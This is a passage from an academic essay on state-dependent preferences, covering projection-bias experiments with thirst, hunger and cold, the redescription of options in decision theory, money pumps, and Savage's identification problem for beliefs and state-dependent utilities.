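The error of 33 cents is 40% of the gap between $1.43 and $0.60, close to the figures for the office workers. But everyone did the hungry session first, so some of the drop may have come from seeing the same 90 snacks again. A group that did the sessions in the opposite order would have helped separate the effect of hunger from the effect of repetition.

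### The pretzel experiments

*Preschoolers' Current Desires Warp Their Choices for the Future* (Cristina Atance and Andrew Meltzoff, 2006) reports an experiment with 48 children aged three to five, divided into four groups. Two groups ate pretzels during a story and became thirsty, and the other two did not. The researchers asked one thirsty group and one other group whether they would like water or pretzels now, and asked the remaining two groups which they would like tomorrow. A University of Washington news release says the thirsty children chose water "almost unanimously" for both times. The children who had not eaten pretzels strongly preferred pretzels for both.

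Boredom with pretzels is unlikely to explain why thirsty children did not choose them for tomorrow. *What will you want tomorrow?* (Martin-Ordas and Atance, 2021) describes a later study in which Caitlin Mahy gave thirsty children some water and asked them again about tomorrow. They changed their answer back to pretzels.

In *These Pretzels Are Making Me Thirsty*, Kramer, Goldfarb and colleagues (2016) gave the test to 56 children aged eight to thirteen and 33 university students, and the adults seemed to do no better than the children. After eating pretzels, 17% of the younger children, 31% of the older ones and 21% of the adults chose pretzels over water for the next day. Of those who chose water, 81% mentioned thirst when explaining why. At the end of a class, the researchers asked a separate group of 32 students who had not eaten pretzels, and 66% chose pretzels.

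Kramer and colleagues' result for adults depended on comparing thirsty people in a laboratory with others in a classroom. Mazachowsky, McKenzie and colleagues (2021), in *“These pretzels are making me thirsty” so I’ll have water tomorrow*, repeated the test with 198 students, randomly assigned to eat pretzels or sit quietly for five minutes in the same laboratory. In the first group 20% chose pretzels for the next day, compared with 21% in the second. The researchers then asked 63 students after lectures, as Kramer and colleagues had done, and only 32% chose pretzels. They had replicated the low figure for thirsty adults but not the high figure for the others, so there is no sign that eating pretzels changed what adults chose for tomorrow. The order in which the experimenter named the two options made more difference, with pretzels getting 26.5% of the choices when named first and 14% when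 named second.

The thirst in this experiment was mild. People who had eaten pretzels drank about 3.6 ounces of water, compared with 2.5 ounces for those who hadn't. Most adults also seem to prefer water to pretzels even when they aren't thirsty, so thirst could increase that preference only a little.

Mazachowsky and colleagues found that, in both groups, the thirstier people were, the more likely they were to choose water for tomorrow. But someone who is usually thirsty at three in the afternoon may be right to expect to be thirsty then tomorrow. People also rated their thirst after making and explaining their choice, so some may have given a rating that fit their choice. The snack and bidding experiments are better evidence about adults because they compare forecasts with what people want in the other state.

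### Coats ordered on cold days

Projection bias should affect what people buy, especially when they buy goods they will keep for a long time. A shopper who gets only one chance to buy a winter coat may mistakenly buy it on a freezing day or pass it up on a mild one. With many chances, these errors no longer balance out, because the shopper can correct a mistaken refusal by buying later but usually can't undo a purchase. Loewenstein and colleagues therefore predict that people will buy too many durable goods.

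Michael Conlin, Ted O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang tested the idea in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007), using records of Americans' mail orders for cold-weather clothing and equipment. A return was some evidence that the buyer had overvalued the item when ordering. The researchers estimated that a temperature 30°F lower on the day of the order raised the probability of a return by 3.95%.

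Cold weather could increase coat orders just by reminding people that they need a coat, but a useful reminder shouldn't lead to more returns. The effect is small for such a large difference in temperature, though many mistakes won't show up as returns, because sending something back is a nuisance and some people keep coats they rarely wear. Cold days may also bring in hastier shoppers, who would send more back in any case.

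### Judging what other people want

Someone judging another person's thirst has to allow for differences in their current states and for differences between them as people. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) argue in *Changing Places* that people first imagine how they themselves would feel in the other person's situation, then adjust for ways the other person is unlike them. If so, a mistake about how they themselves would feel carries over into their judgment of the other person.

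Van Boven and Loewenstein tested this at a university gym in 2003. They stopped people on their way to at least 20 minutes of hard exercise and offered each a bottle of water for filling in a short survey. They randomly assigned people to take the survey before or after exercising. Participants read about three hikers lost in the Colorado woods without food or water. They then said whether hunger or thirst would trouble the hikers more, and how they themselves would feel in the hikers' place.

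| Percentage who answered | Before exercise | After exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Thirst would be worse for the hikers | 57% | 88% |
| Thirst would be worse for me | 61% | 92% |
| The hikers would regret the lack of water more | 52% | 82% |
| I would regret the lack of water more | 61% | 88% |

Both groups read about the same hikers, so their different answers can't both be accurate. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, since the hikers were fictional. The gym-goers who had just exercised may have had a better idea of what serious thirst is like.

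People's predictions about the hikers closely followed their predictions about themselves. Once the researchers controlled for people's predictions about themselves, neither exercise nor current thirst helped explain their predictions about the hikers. This fits the two-stage account, but people answered both sets of questions on one survey, so their answers could also have matched because they wanted to be consistent. In a separate study with a similar story, 79% of participants wrote without prompting that they had imagined themselves in the hikers' place.

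People may not do this for everyone. The Jury Expert's *Polar Opposites* (2012), by the psychologists Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth, describes two experiments in which the lost hiker was a left-wing Democrat who supported gay rights for some participants, and a right-wing Republican who opposed them for others. The first experiment used 120 students at the University of Michigan in January, half of them in a warm library and half at a nearby bus stop, where the temperature averaged 6°F (−14°C). In the second, 141 students ate salty snacks with or without a cup of water. The table gives the percentages who thought the hiker's worst problem was cold (in the first experiment) or thirst (in the second).

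| Participant's own state | Hiker with similar politics | Hiker with opposing politics |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors in the cold | 94% | 55% |
| Indoors | 57% | 63% |
| Thirsty | 71% | 37% |
| Not thirsty | 20% | 26% |

Cold and thirst strongly affected judgments of a like-minded hiker but had no clear effect on judgments of a political opponent. O'Brien and Ellsworth conclude that dissimilarity removes the effect altogether. This conclusion is a little strong for the thirst experiment, where the thirsty and non-thirsty groups still differ by 11 points in the last column. With about 35 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real but smaller effect. Students in the first experiment also chose whether to be at the bus stop or in the library, although water was assigned at random in the second.

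O'Brien and Ellsworth also asked 62 Michigan students, before or after lunch, what share of a university's budget should go on food. For their own university, hungry students gave an average of 19% and students who had eaten gave 11%. For Ohio State, a rival, both groups said about 11%. In this case hunger changed what students would do for others as well as what they believed about them, but only when the others were at their own university.

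Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Projection of Visceral Needs*, also found that thirsty people attributed more thirst to others, but the effect disappeared once they had drunk. In their second study, it was also stronger when people felt generally similar to the person they were judging. Three sets of researchers have now found that people's own thirst affects their judgments of others, so the hiker result has held up better than the adult pretzel result.

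In the snack experiment, thirsty and quenched students gave roughly the same answer about an opponent, so their own state distorted it less. This doesn't show that people judge their opponents' needs more accurately, because both groups could have been wrong, and none of the other experiments shows it either.

### How much outsiders can tell

To measure how accurately people predict each other's preferences, researchers need to know what those preferences are. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein measured them in 2000 with coffee mugs. People usually demand more to give up a mug they own than others will pay for it, so ownership acts as a state that changes what the mug is worth to them. Loewenstein and colleagues report that owners asked for an average of $6.37 and buyers offered $1.85. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers guessed that owners would ask for $4.39, although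 both could earn money for accurate guesses. Both groups knew whether the other would value the mug more or less than they did, but they underestimated the difference by about 45%, a slightly larger error than people made about their own future snacks.

Healthy people also misjudge what life is like for the sick. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, people without kidney disease guessed that life on dialysis would rate 0.39, while dialysis patients rated it 0.56. The gap grew when other researchers made such scales more precise, which suggests that it doesn't arise just because patients use the scale differently. Patients waiting for a kidney transplant overestimated how much receiving one would affect their own well-being. A year later, those who had received a kidney were less well off than they had predicted, and those who had not were better off.

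Adults do much better when somebody tells them what state the other person is in. Martin-Ordas and Atance had an experimenter tell 24 adults that she had just eaten salty crisps, that she was very thirsty, and that she generally liked crisps more than water. Half were asked which she would want now, and only 17% said crisps. The other half were asked which she would want tomorrow, and 92% said crisps. Children aged three to five mostly chose water for her at both times, even though they had not been eating crisps themselves. The experimenter had practically given the adults the answer, and the researchers scored their replies by her stated preference without checking what she wanted the next day. Still, the adults had no trouble understanding that her thirst would pass.

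Step 2 of the argument from thirst and hunger includes the claim that outsiders judge other people's states poorly. This is true of people who have to guess, because they rely on their own state and so err in a predictable direction, but it is less true of people who have some information. Suppose a caterer at the office workers' building had to give everyone the same kind of snack. Serving chocolate and crisps at both times of day would have matched what an average of 52% of the workers chose for the state they were in. Serving fruit after lunch and chocolate and crisps in the late afternoon would have matched 76%. The caterer could do this knowing only the time of day, but could not tell which workers were in the other 24%.

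A person planning for their own future is in a similar position to the caterer. The office workers misjudged what they would want in a week by 31 to 42% of the true change, and mug owners and buyers misjudged each other by about 45%. Ana knows better than any outsider that she is thirsty now. But when she packs for tomorrow's train, she may have only a small advantage over someone who knows her and knows when she last ate.

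## One stable ranking or many changing ones

According to step 3 of the argument from thirst and hunger, no single ranking of goods describes Ana. A common reply is that she does have one stable ranking, but that its entries are goods in particular states. Water when she is thirsty and water when she is hungry then count as two options, each with a fixed place in one list. Philosophers call this redescription, or reindividuation. Here is a list Ana could have, with 1 as the best place:

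| | When thirsty | When hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 1 | 4 |
| Bread | 3 | 2 |

Water ranks above bread in the first column and below it in the second. On both days Ana takes the highest option she can get. Her state determines which two of the four options she can get, so her choices change while the list stays the same.

### What might stay fixed

One version of this reply separates ends from means. Ana always wants to be free of thirst and hunger, and she wants water and bread only as means to those ends. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks depends on whether they want warmth, a shelter or a sculpture.

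But the ends must come in degrees. Ana takes the water when she is very thirsty and slightly hungry, and the bread when she is slightly thirsty and very hungry, though she would like relief from both needs each time. A fixed ranking of "relief from thirst" and "relief from hunger" would predict the same choice both times. A ranking with entries such as "relief from severe thirst" and "relief from slight hunger" predicts her choices correctly, as does Keramati and Gutkin's single drive function.

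Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, considers a person who is going on a picnic with friends and can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. The person prefers the bathing suit but would switch on learning that the picnic will not be near water. If the consequences of the decision are owning the suit and owning the racket, this information has reversed a preference between consequences, which Savage's theory does not allow. Savage answers that buying either one is an act, and that the consequences are experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach without shade and fiddling with a new racket while everyone else swims. News about the location changes which experience each purchase would lead to, but it doesn't change how the person ranks the experiences.

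Savage thought that carrying this analysis "to its limit" would remove every reversal, and he adopted that as a postulate. The swimming example looks easy partly because "refreshing" is already a judgment. A person can swim the same distance in the same lake on a hot day and on a cold one, and find only the first swim refreshing. If a description may include how good the experience is, a stable ranking is certain to exist, but we learn very little from it.

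Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, made a much larger claim, that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. In their theory, households combine the goods they buy with time, skill and other inputs to produce what they really want, which Stigler and Becker call commodities. Tastes for commodities stay constant, but the cost of producing commodities varies.

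Their main example is music. People who hear a lot of good music often come to want more of it, which looks like a change of taste. Stigler and Becker write the commodity, music appreciation, as M = M(t, S), where t is time spent listening and S is the skill that past listening has built up. Suppose an hour of either person's time is worth $20, and a novice gets one unit of appreciation from an hour while an experienced listener gets four. A unit then costs the novice $20 and the experienced listener $5. The experienced listener consumes more appreciation because it has become cheaper.

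Past heroin use has the opposite effect, making each further unit of the commodity, euphoria, harder to produce. Suppose a user at first takes ten doses to get ten units of euphoria, but later each dose yields only half a unit. If the user cuts back to eight units, they now need sixteen doses. Heroin use has grown and euphoria has fallen, although the user's taste for euphoria has not changed. This explanation depends on people taking drugs for the euphoria. It does not fit the cocaine users whom Robinson and Berridge describe, who favoured a dose too weak for them to notice.

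The theory fits thirst better than it fits heroin. Ana can "produce" relief from thirst with a glass of water, and the same glass produces much more relief after a walk in the sun. The other input is the state of her body, which a researcher can measure, or at least control by choosing when she drinks. A listener's stock of musical skill is harder to observe. If researchers infer it only from how much music the person now seeks out, it can't explain why the person seeks out that much.

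Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis can't be proved directly, and defend it as a way of doing research. They argue that an economist who accepts that tastes have changed stops looking for an explanation, while one who rejects this keeps looking for changes in prices and incomes. That may be good advice, but it is only indirect evidence that tastes are stable. The claim that people share the same tastes needs more support. If Ben takes the bread when he is exactly as thirsty and hungry as Ana, Stigler and Becker have to find some difference in his skills, history or costs. If they succeeded for everyone, one long list would describe the whole population, contrary to step 3. Redescribing Ana's options requires less, since she and Ben could each have a stable list of their own.

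### Which differences count

Redescription causes trouble if any difference at all may go into the description of an option. The economist Amartya Sen gave an example in which adding a detail seems perfectly reasonable. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells it as follows. A friend offers a guest two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever one the guest leaves. The guest chooses:

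- a big apple over an orange
- an orange over a small apple
- a small apple over a big apple, out of politeness.

These choices are circular, so no ranking of the three fruits fits them. But taking the big apple is rude if it leaves the host a smaller one, and not if it leaves an orange. If taking the big apple counts as a different option in each case, the choices are no longer circular. In another of Sen's examples, a person would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The person learns something about the acquaintance from the second offer, so tea with him is no longer the same option.

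The philosopher John Broome argued that relabelling options in this way can leave transitivity ruling nothing out, which he calls the emptiness problem. Suppose someone goes round in the same circle for no reason, and a defender labels each fruit with the other fruit on offer. The three choices now involve six different options, such as "orange rather than big apple" and "orange rather than small apple". Each option appears in only one choice, so some transitive ranking will fit whatever the person does. Labelling options with the time would have the same effect, because nobody faces the same moment twice.

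Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering, but not when he could visit Rome. Broome proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If the appearance of cowardice is a good reason for such a preference, these two ways of staying at home are different options and Maurice's preferences are consistent. Otherwise they are the same option and his preferences are inconsistent. Alternatively, Broome would allow them to be described as different options but require Maurice to be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference.

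Ana passes this test easily because thirst is a good reason to value a glass of water more. "Water when thirsty" and "water when not thirsty" are therefore different options, while "water on a Tuesday" and "water on a Wednesday" are the same option if nothing else differs between the days. But Broome's test requires a judgment about which reasons are good, which observers cannot get from choices alone. It is also unwelcome to anyone who agrees with David Hume that no preference is irrational by itself, though a conflict between preferences may be.

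James Dreier tried to avoid judging Maurice's reasons by asking whether he would rather have "home, when the alternative was Rome" than go mountaineering. No real choice offers Maurice these two options, but if he can imagine the comparison and prefers home, Dreier thinks his circle of choices is rational. If Maurice had not noticed the circle, or had noticed and did not care, Dreier would call his preferences irrational. Mamou objects with the example of a woman who makes the same three choices because visiting Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. Her reason seems as good as Maurice's, but nothing in her story implies that she would rather stay at home than go mountaineering. Mamou concludes that decision theory has to take for granted a description of what matters to the person, and that a separate theory should explain where it comes from.

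Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane raised a different objection, which applies even to well-chosen descriptions. Savage defines a preference between two consequences as a preference between two acts, each of which yields one of those consequences in every state of nature. If "water when thirsty" is a consequence, one of these acts must give it to Ana even when she isn't thirsty, which is impossible. "A refreshing swim with friends" has the same problem if one of the possible picnics is nowhere near water. Putting the state into the description of a prize removes the reversals, but it can make the prize impossible in every other state. Ana could be asked to compare only prizes that are possible in the same state, but then no comparison would connect the two columns of her list.

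### Paying to swap and swap back

A classic argument for consistent preferences is that inconsistent ones let other people take your money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each exchange she likes. She trades A for C, C for B, and B for A with a dealer. She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again. This works only if she can trade combinations of stamps and money, and if she will always pay something for the next exchange, however many she has already made.

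A dealer can try something similar with Ana. On the first day she is thirsty and has only a piece of bread. She gives the dealer the bread and 20 cents for a glass of water, which she drinks. The next day she is hungry and has only a glass of water, so she gives him that and another 20 cents for a piece of bread, which she eats. She has paid 40 cents, but in her own judgment she has not lost anything, because without the dealer she would have had bread when she was thirsty and water when she was hungry.

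Now suppose she is trading food for tomorrow's train journey, when she will be hungry. She has already packed bread, but she is thirsty this evening, so she pays 20 cents to swap it for a bottle of water, which she must leave unopened. In the morning she is hungry and pays another 20 cents to swap it back. She boards the train with the bread she started with and 40 cents less. Keeping the bread and the 40 cents would have been better by both her thirsty ranking and her hungry one. The dealer could do this again whenever her state changed between packing and leaving.

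She loses money because she uses the wrong column when she packs, not because her columns have different orders. The list at the start ranks bread when hungry above water when hungry, and it would have protected her if she had applied it to the state she would be in on the train.

Paying twice can also be reasonable if Ana does not know what state she will be in. Suppose there is a 70% chance that she will be thirsty on the train and a 30% chance that she will be hungry, and that the right item is worth $2 more to her than the wrong one. If the dealer leaves tonight, swapping the bread for water raises her expected benefit from 60 cents to $1.40, well worth the 20-cent fee. If he will also be on the train, she should wait, because waiting costs her 14 cents on average, while swapping now and swapping back if necessary costs 26.

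Krügel and Uhl (2021), in *The Behavioral Economics of Intrapersonal Conflict*, describe a harder case, in which someone has the money for a handmade surfboard or a snowboard. In summer she orders the surfboard, though it will not be ready until the following summer. She correctly predicts that in winter she would choose the snowboard, but she disagrees with her winter self about how to spend the money. If she paid a fee to change the order every winter and another to change it back every summer, she would end up with her original order and less money, which would please neither self.

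Listing each good with its state does not settle this disagreement. In both seasons she compares a surfboard in summer with a snowboard in winter, but her ranking depends on when she chooses. A defender could add the season of choosing to the description, but that difference probably does not justify a preference between otherwise identical surfboards. Adding it would also hide the disagreement that causes the loss.

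In the office snack study, all the workers choosing for a hungry afternoon faced the same options, yet those who were hungry when they chose picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who were full, so their stated rankings of snack-and-state pairs were not stable. Loewenstein and colleagues infer that the full workers misjudged what they would want. Krügel and Uhl reply that some may have known what they would want and tried to overrule it, since a person who disapproves of chocolate when full may disapprove of eating it at any time. The researchers gave the workers an unexpected chance to choose again just before the snack arrived, but this can't settle the dispute, because people would change their minds under either explanation. The workers may have had a stable ranking and applied it badly if Loewenstein and colleagues are right, but if Krügel and Uhl are, some workers had no single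 ranking even of these pairs.

### Stable weights and changing moods

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?!*, keep the options the same and let the person's attention change. The person has one fixed ranking of combinations of properties, but in each state only the salient properties affect their preferences. In the paper's example, cakes can be sweet, healthy, both or neither, and the person ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither. The person prefers a cake that is only healthy to one that is only sweet when both properties are salient, but prefers the sweet cake when only sweetness is salient. Hungry and full office workers might differ in the same way.

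They prefer this to an ever longer list of options. If preferences changed only when a person learned which finely described option was on offer, someone who learned only by ruling out possibilities could not keep switching back and forth unless the list had a separate option for each occasion. Ana's two goods and two states already make 1,460 options if she treats each day of the year separately. New information also would not explain a man who stays out of a bar because he expects the sight of the wine to change what he wants, since he already knows what is inside.

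Dietrich and List's model excludes some behaviour. If saltiness is the only salient property in two states, a person cannot prefer the salty option in one and the unsalted option in the other. Rats seem to make this switch when a shortage of sodium makes them like very salty water. Dietrich and List could answer that a different property, such as restoring sodium, becomes salient in the second state. Such answers could fit the model to any behaviour unless researchers limit the properties in advance. If at most three yes-or-no properties can be salient at once, for example, a person in any one state can sort options into no more than eight levels of preference.

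In *State dependent choice* (2015), Manzini and Mariotti also explain choices by attributes, but in their theory how urgent each attribute is depends on the person's psychological state. The theory allows more patterns of choice than a single ranking does, though it still rules out some, so researchers can test it against records of choices. In an earlier version, *Moody Choice* (2010), they argue that this holds even if nobody can predict the person's mood, because choices from one menu limit what the theory allows the person to choose from another.

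A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose soup is partly thirst-quenching and partly filling:

| | Relieves thirst | Relieves hunger |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 1 | 0 |
| Soup | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Bread | 0 | 1 |

Ana always picks the item that does best on whichever attribute is more urgent. An observer who cannot see her state might see her choose water or bread from the full menu, but should never see her choose soup, because another item is always better on the urgent attribute. If she sometimes takes bread from the full menu, she should also sometimes take it when the only options are bread and soup, provided the same moods occur on both kinds of occasion. Removing the water gives her no reason to turn down bread when she is hungry. If the menu has only water and bread, any sequence of choices fits some sequence of moods, so the observer needs a third option to learn anything.

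Strict urgency of this kind is probably too simple. In the drive model, if Ana has a deficit of 2 in both water and food, soup is worth 3.27 to her, while water and bread are each worth only 1.53, so she should take the soup. An experiment offering all three items could distinguish the two accounts.

Manzini and Mariotti apply their theory to taxi drivers, some of whom seem to stop work early on days when fares are good, even though an extra hour would earn them the most then. This is hard to explain if drivers have a fixed ranking of money and free time. It makes more sense if earning money becomes less urgent to a driver once the day's takings reach a certain amount.

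### How much better one pair is than another

Ana's two choices leave much of her ranking undetermined. There are 24 ways to rank the four good-and-state pairs without ties, and six of them put water first when she is thirsty and bread first when she is hungry. Choosing among the six requires comparisons across the two states, such as whether water when thirsty is better than bread when hungry. *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016) treats a ranking of such pairs as realistic in principle but questions whether anyone can observe it. Ana could reveal some of it if she expected to be thirsty one day and hungry the next, and had to choose which day to get the item she would prefer that day.

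Even a complete list would only rank the pairs. Suppose Ana will spend one thirsty day and one hungry day in a mountain hut, and can stock it with only water or only bread. Each of the two rows below gives invented utilities that match the list at the start. The last two columns show her total utility over the two days.

| | Water when thirsty | Bread when hungry | Bread when thirsty | Water when hungry | Total with only water | Total with only bread |
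|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| Second set | 10 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 |

She should stock water in the first case and bread in the second, though her ranking of the four pairs is the same in both. If the value of one day's food and drink does not depend on the other day's, her choice shows which total is larger. If she did not know whether each day would leave her thirsty or hungry, her choice would also depend on how likely she thought each was, and an observer would have to separate her beliefs from her wants.

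## Uncertain states and the limits of what choices reveal

Ana is packing for a walk tomorrow and has room for a bottle of water or a loaf of bread. If the day is hot she will mostly be thirsty, and if it is cool she will mostly be hungry. Decision theorists call hot and cool weather states of nature, meaning ways the world may turn out that are unknown when she packs. In expected utility theory, she multiplies an item's utility in each state by the probability she gives to that state, adds the results, and packs the item with the larger sum:

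expected utility of x = p(hot) · U(x, hot) + p(cool) · U(x, cool)

Suppose she thinks the two kinds of weather equally likely, and having neither item is worth 0 to her in both.

| | Utility if hot | Utility if cool | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Bread | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

An observer who sees her pack the water may want to infer from her choices her beliefs about the weather and how much she values water and bread. Savage's theory of decision seemed to make this possible.

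### Savage's rule for prizes

In Savage's theory, an act is anything that yields a definite consequence in each state. *Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu, 2015) retells his example of a man finishing an omelet, who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. If he breaks it into the bowl, he gets a six-egg omelet or ruins the other five. Breaking it into a saucer first is safer, but leaves him a saucer to wash. Savage proved that if a person's choices among a rich enough set of acts satisfy certain postulates, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, together with a utility for each consequence. An observer who saw enough of the man's choices could then work out how likely he thinks the egg is to be rotten and how much he dislikes washing up.

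In Savage's theory, utility depends only on the consequence, so a prize has the same utility in every state. His third and fourth postulates, P3 and P4, are meant to support this. P3 requires that if a person would rather have one prize than another whatever happens, they also prefer it given any particular event that matters to their choices. Ana violates P3 because she would rather carry water than bread, but would prefer the bread if she knew the day would be cool.

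P4 requires that if a person would rather bet on one event than on another, they keep that preference whatever the prize is. Suppose Ana thinks hot and cool weather equally likely, and can choose to have a bottle of water delivered either if it is hot or if it is cool. She chooses delivery in the heat, which is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 to her, over delivery in the cool, which is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Offered a loaf of bread on the same terms, she chooses delivery in the cool, which is worth 1 to her, over delivery in the heat, which is worth 0.5. An observer who infers her beliefs from her bets would conclude from the water that she thinks heat more likely than cool, and from the bread that she thinks it less likely.

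Neither bet is irrational. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, points out that the measuring technique works only if people satisfy P4, but that people can be rational without satisfying it.

### One set of choices, many possible beliefs

If Ana's utilities may depend on the state, her choices among acts no longer show what she believes. Each state contributes only the product of its probability and the utility of what she gets there. Take any other probabilities q that give every state some chance, and define new utilities by

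V(x, s) = p(s) · U(x, s) / q(s)

Then q(s) · V(x, s) = p(s) · U(x, s) in every state, so each act has the same total as before and Ana makes the same choices. Here are three descriptions of her:

| Probability of heat | Water if hot | Water if cool | Bread if hot | Bread if cool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 5 |
| 0.33 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Water has an expected utility of 2.5 and bread 1.5 in every row. In the second row, Ana values water the same in any weather and expects a hot day. In the third, she values bread the same in any weather and expects a cool day. She would choose water in every row, so her choice can't reveal which combination of values and beliefs she holds. Decision theorists call this the identification problem.

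If the observer offers Ana only bets with water as the prize, her choices satisfy both P3 and P4. Savage's method then puts her probability of heat at 80%, although she believes it is 50%. The postulates guarantee that one description with constant utilities fits her choices, but not that this description is true.

The observer can't avoid the problem by using bets with money, as Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 with the example of a person who can be paid in dollars or yen. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a version with two exchange rates. Suppose tomorrow a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen. Ben is indifferent between winning a dollar if the rate is 100 and winning a dollar if it is 200. For small sums, this suggests that he thinks the two rates are equally likely.

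But a dollar is worth 100 yen to him at one rate and 200 yen at the other, so he is also indifferent between winning 100 yen if the rate is 100 and winning 200 yen if the rate is 200. An observer who assumes that a yen, rather than a dollar, is worth the same to him at both rates must therefore infer different probabilities from the same bets, two thirds for the rate of 100 and one third for the rate of 200.

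The first answer is right if Ben shops at home, where a dollar buys the same groceries at either exchange rate, and the second is right if he is about to spend the money in Tokyo. If he plans to do both, both answers may be wrong. The observer could ask Ben about his travel plans, but can't learn them from his bets on the exchange rate.

The ambiguity between beliefs and utilities has no natural limit. Baccelli (2021) notes in *Expected Utility in 3D* that one could describe everyone who satisfies Savage's postulates as having the same beliefs, for example that every state is equally likely, and attribute all differences in their behaviour to their utilities.

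### The husband and the operation

The economist Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Leonard Savage dated 8 January 1971, which Jacques Drèze printed in a book of essays in 1987. Aumann's case concerns a man whose wife needs an operation that she may not survive. In Baccelli's fuller version, the operation will either kill or cure her. The husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and his wife would like to know what he really thinks of her chances. A decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome. But her death would change his life and may also change what money is worth to him.

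Baccelli distinguishes four ways this could happen. In each, x dollars are worth x to the husband if she survives.

| Husband | Worth of x dollars if she dies | His real probability that she survives | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | Different beliefs at different stakes |
| Ascetic | −x | 2/3 | Her death is less likely than something impossible |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | She is certain to survive |
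| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | She has a 2/3 chance of surviving |

The cautious husband would avoid risks if his wife died. A prize of x dollars is worth √x to him if she dies and x if she survives. He can choose a bet that pays a prize if she dies, or one that pays the same prize if she survives and he also wins a one-in-five draw. He thinks the first bet has a 50% chance of paying and the second 10%. If the prize is $100, he chooses the second bet, because it is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and the first only 0.5 × √100 = 5. If the prize is $9, he chooses the first, which is worth 0.5 × √9 = 1.5, while the second is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. His choice between the bets changes with the size of the prize, which violates P4.

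The ascetic husband would give up worldly things if his wife died, and would then rather not have money. He turns down even a free bet that pays if she dies, so he seems to consider her death less likely than an impossible event. He violates P3 but satisfies P4. A person can therefore satisfy P4 without satisfying P3, although some theorists treat P3 as the weaker, ordinal half of state-independence and P4 as the stronger, cardinal half.

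The decision theorist can at least see that something is wrong with these two men's bets, because they make no sense as probabilities. But the devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so their bets yield coherent probabilities that don't match their beliefs. The devastated husband will pay nothing for a bet on his wife's death because nothing would matter to him afterwards, but someone who was sure she would survive would also pay nothing.

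Savage answered Aumann much as he had the picnic example, by redescribing the prizes. The husband's consequences become "$50 and she has survived" and "$50 and she has died", and he may value these differently without violating Savage's axioms. But as with "water when thirsty", he must then rank impossible acts, such as one that yields "$50 and she has survived" even if the operation kills her. *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) makes the broader objection that it makes no sense to assume the same consequences are available in every state when one of the risks is death.

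Gaifman and Liu reduce the number of impossible acts the theory requires. They show that for problems with finitely many acts, events and consequences, only two prizes need to be available in every state, and everything else can be rated against those two. The man with the omelet no longer has to imagine making a good six-egg omelet with a rotten egg, but the problem of Aumann's husband remains. If the two prizes are $100 and nothing, his beliefs can be inferred correctly with this method only if getting the $100 matters as much to him if his wife dies as if she lives.

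Savage told Aumann that the problem was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

How serious the problem is in practice depends on how much the value of money varies between states. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, changes the example to a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed. The policy would leave her $90,000 better off if he does and $10,000 worse off if he recovers. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must put his chance of recovery at 90%.

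In the example from Tsakas's *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), she privately estimates only a 10% chance that he will recover. For this to fit her indifference about the insurance, a dollar would have to be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovered as if he didn't, which seems extreme. If it were worth only twice as much, her indifference would imply an estimate of 82%. Effects of the size that Finkelstein and colleagues found for a person's own illness would distort the inferred probability even less. If illness reduces the value of money by 20%, an observer who ignores this will misjudge a person's probability of falling ill by less than six percentage points. The error is much larger for water, which may be worth almost nothing to Ana one day and a great deal the next.

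### Leaving beliefs and wants together

Some theorists think there is no problem to solve. If the goal is to predict what Ana will choose, the products p · U are enough, however they are divided into beliefs and utilities. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, show that such a theory amounts to Savage's postulates without P4 and can still describe how a person responds to new information. The model in *Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions* (2026) makes utilities depend on the state by construction, so it too generally does not separate beliefs from tastes.

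This works for a shopkeeper who wants to know how much water Ana will buy. But sometimes people want to know what someone else believes so they can make their own decision. Tsakas gives the example of an investor who consults an expert on house prices but does not care whether the expert will buy a house. The surgeon's wife also wants to know his estimate, not how he would bet.

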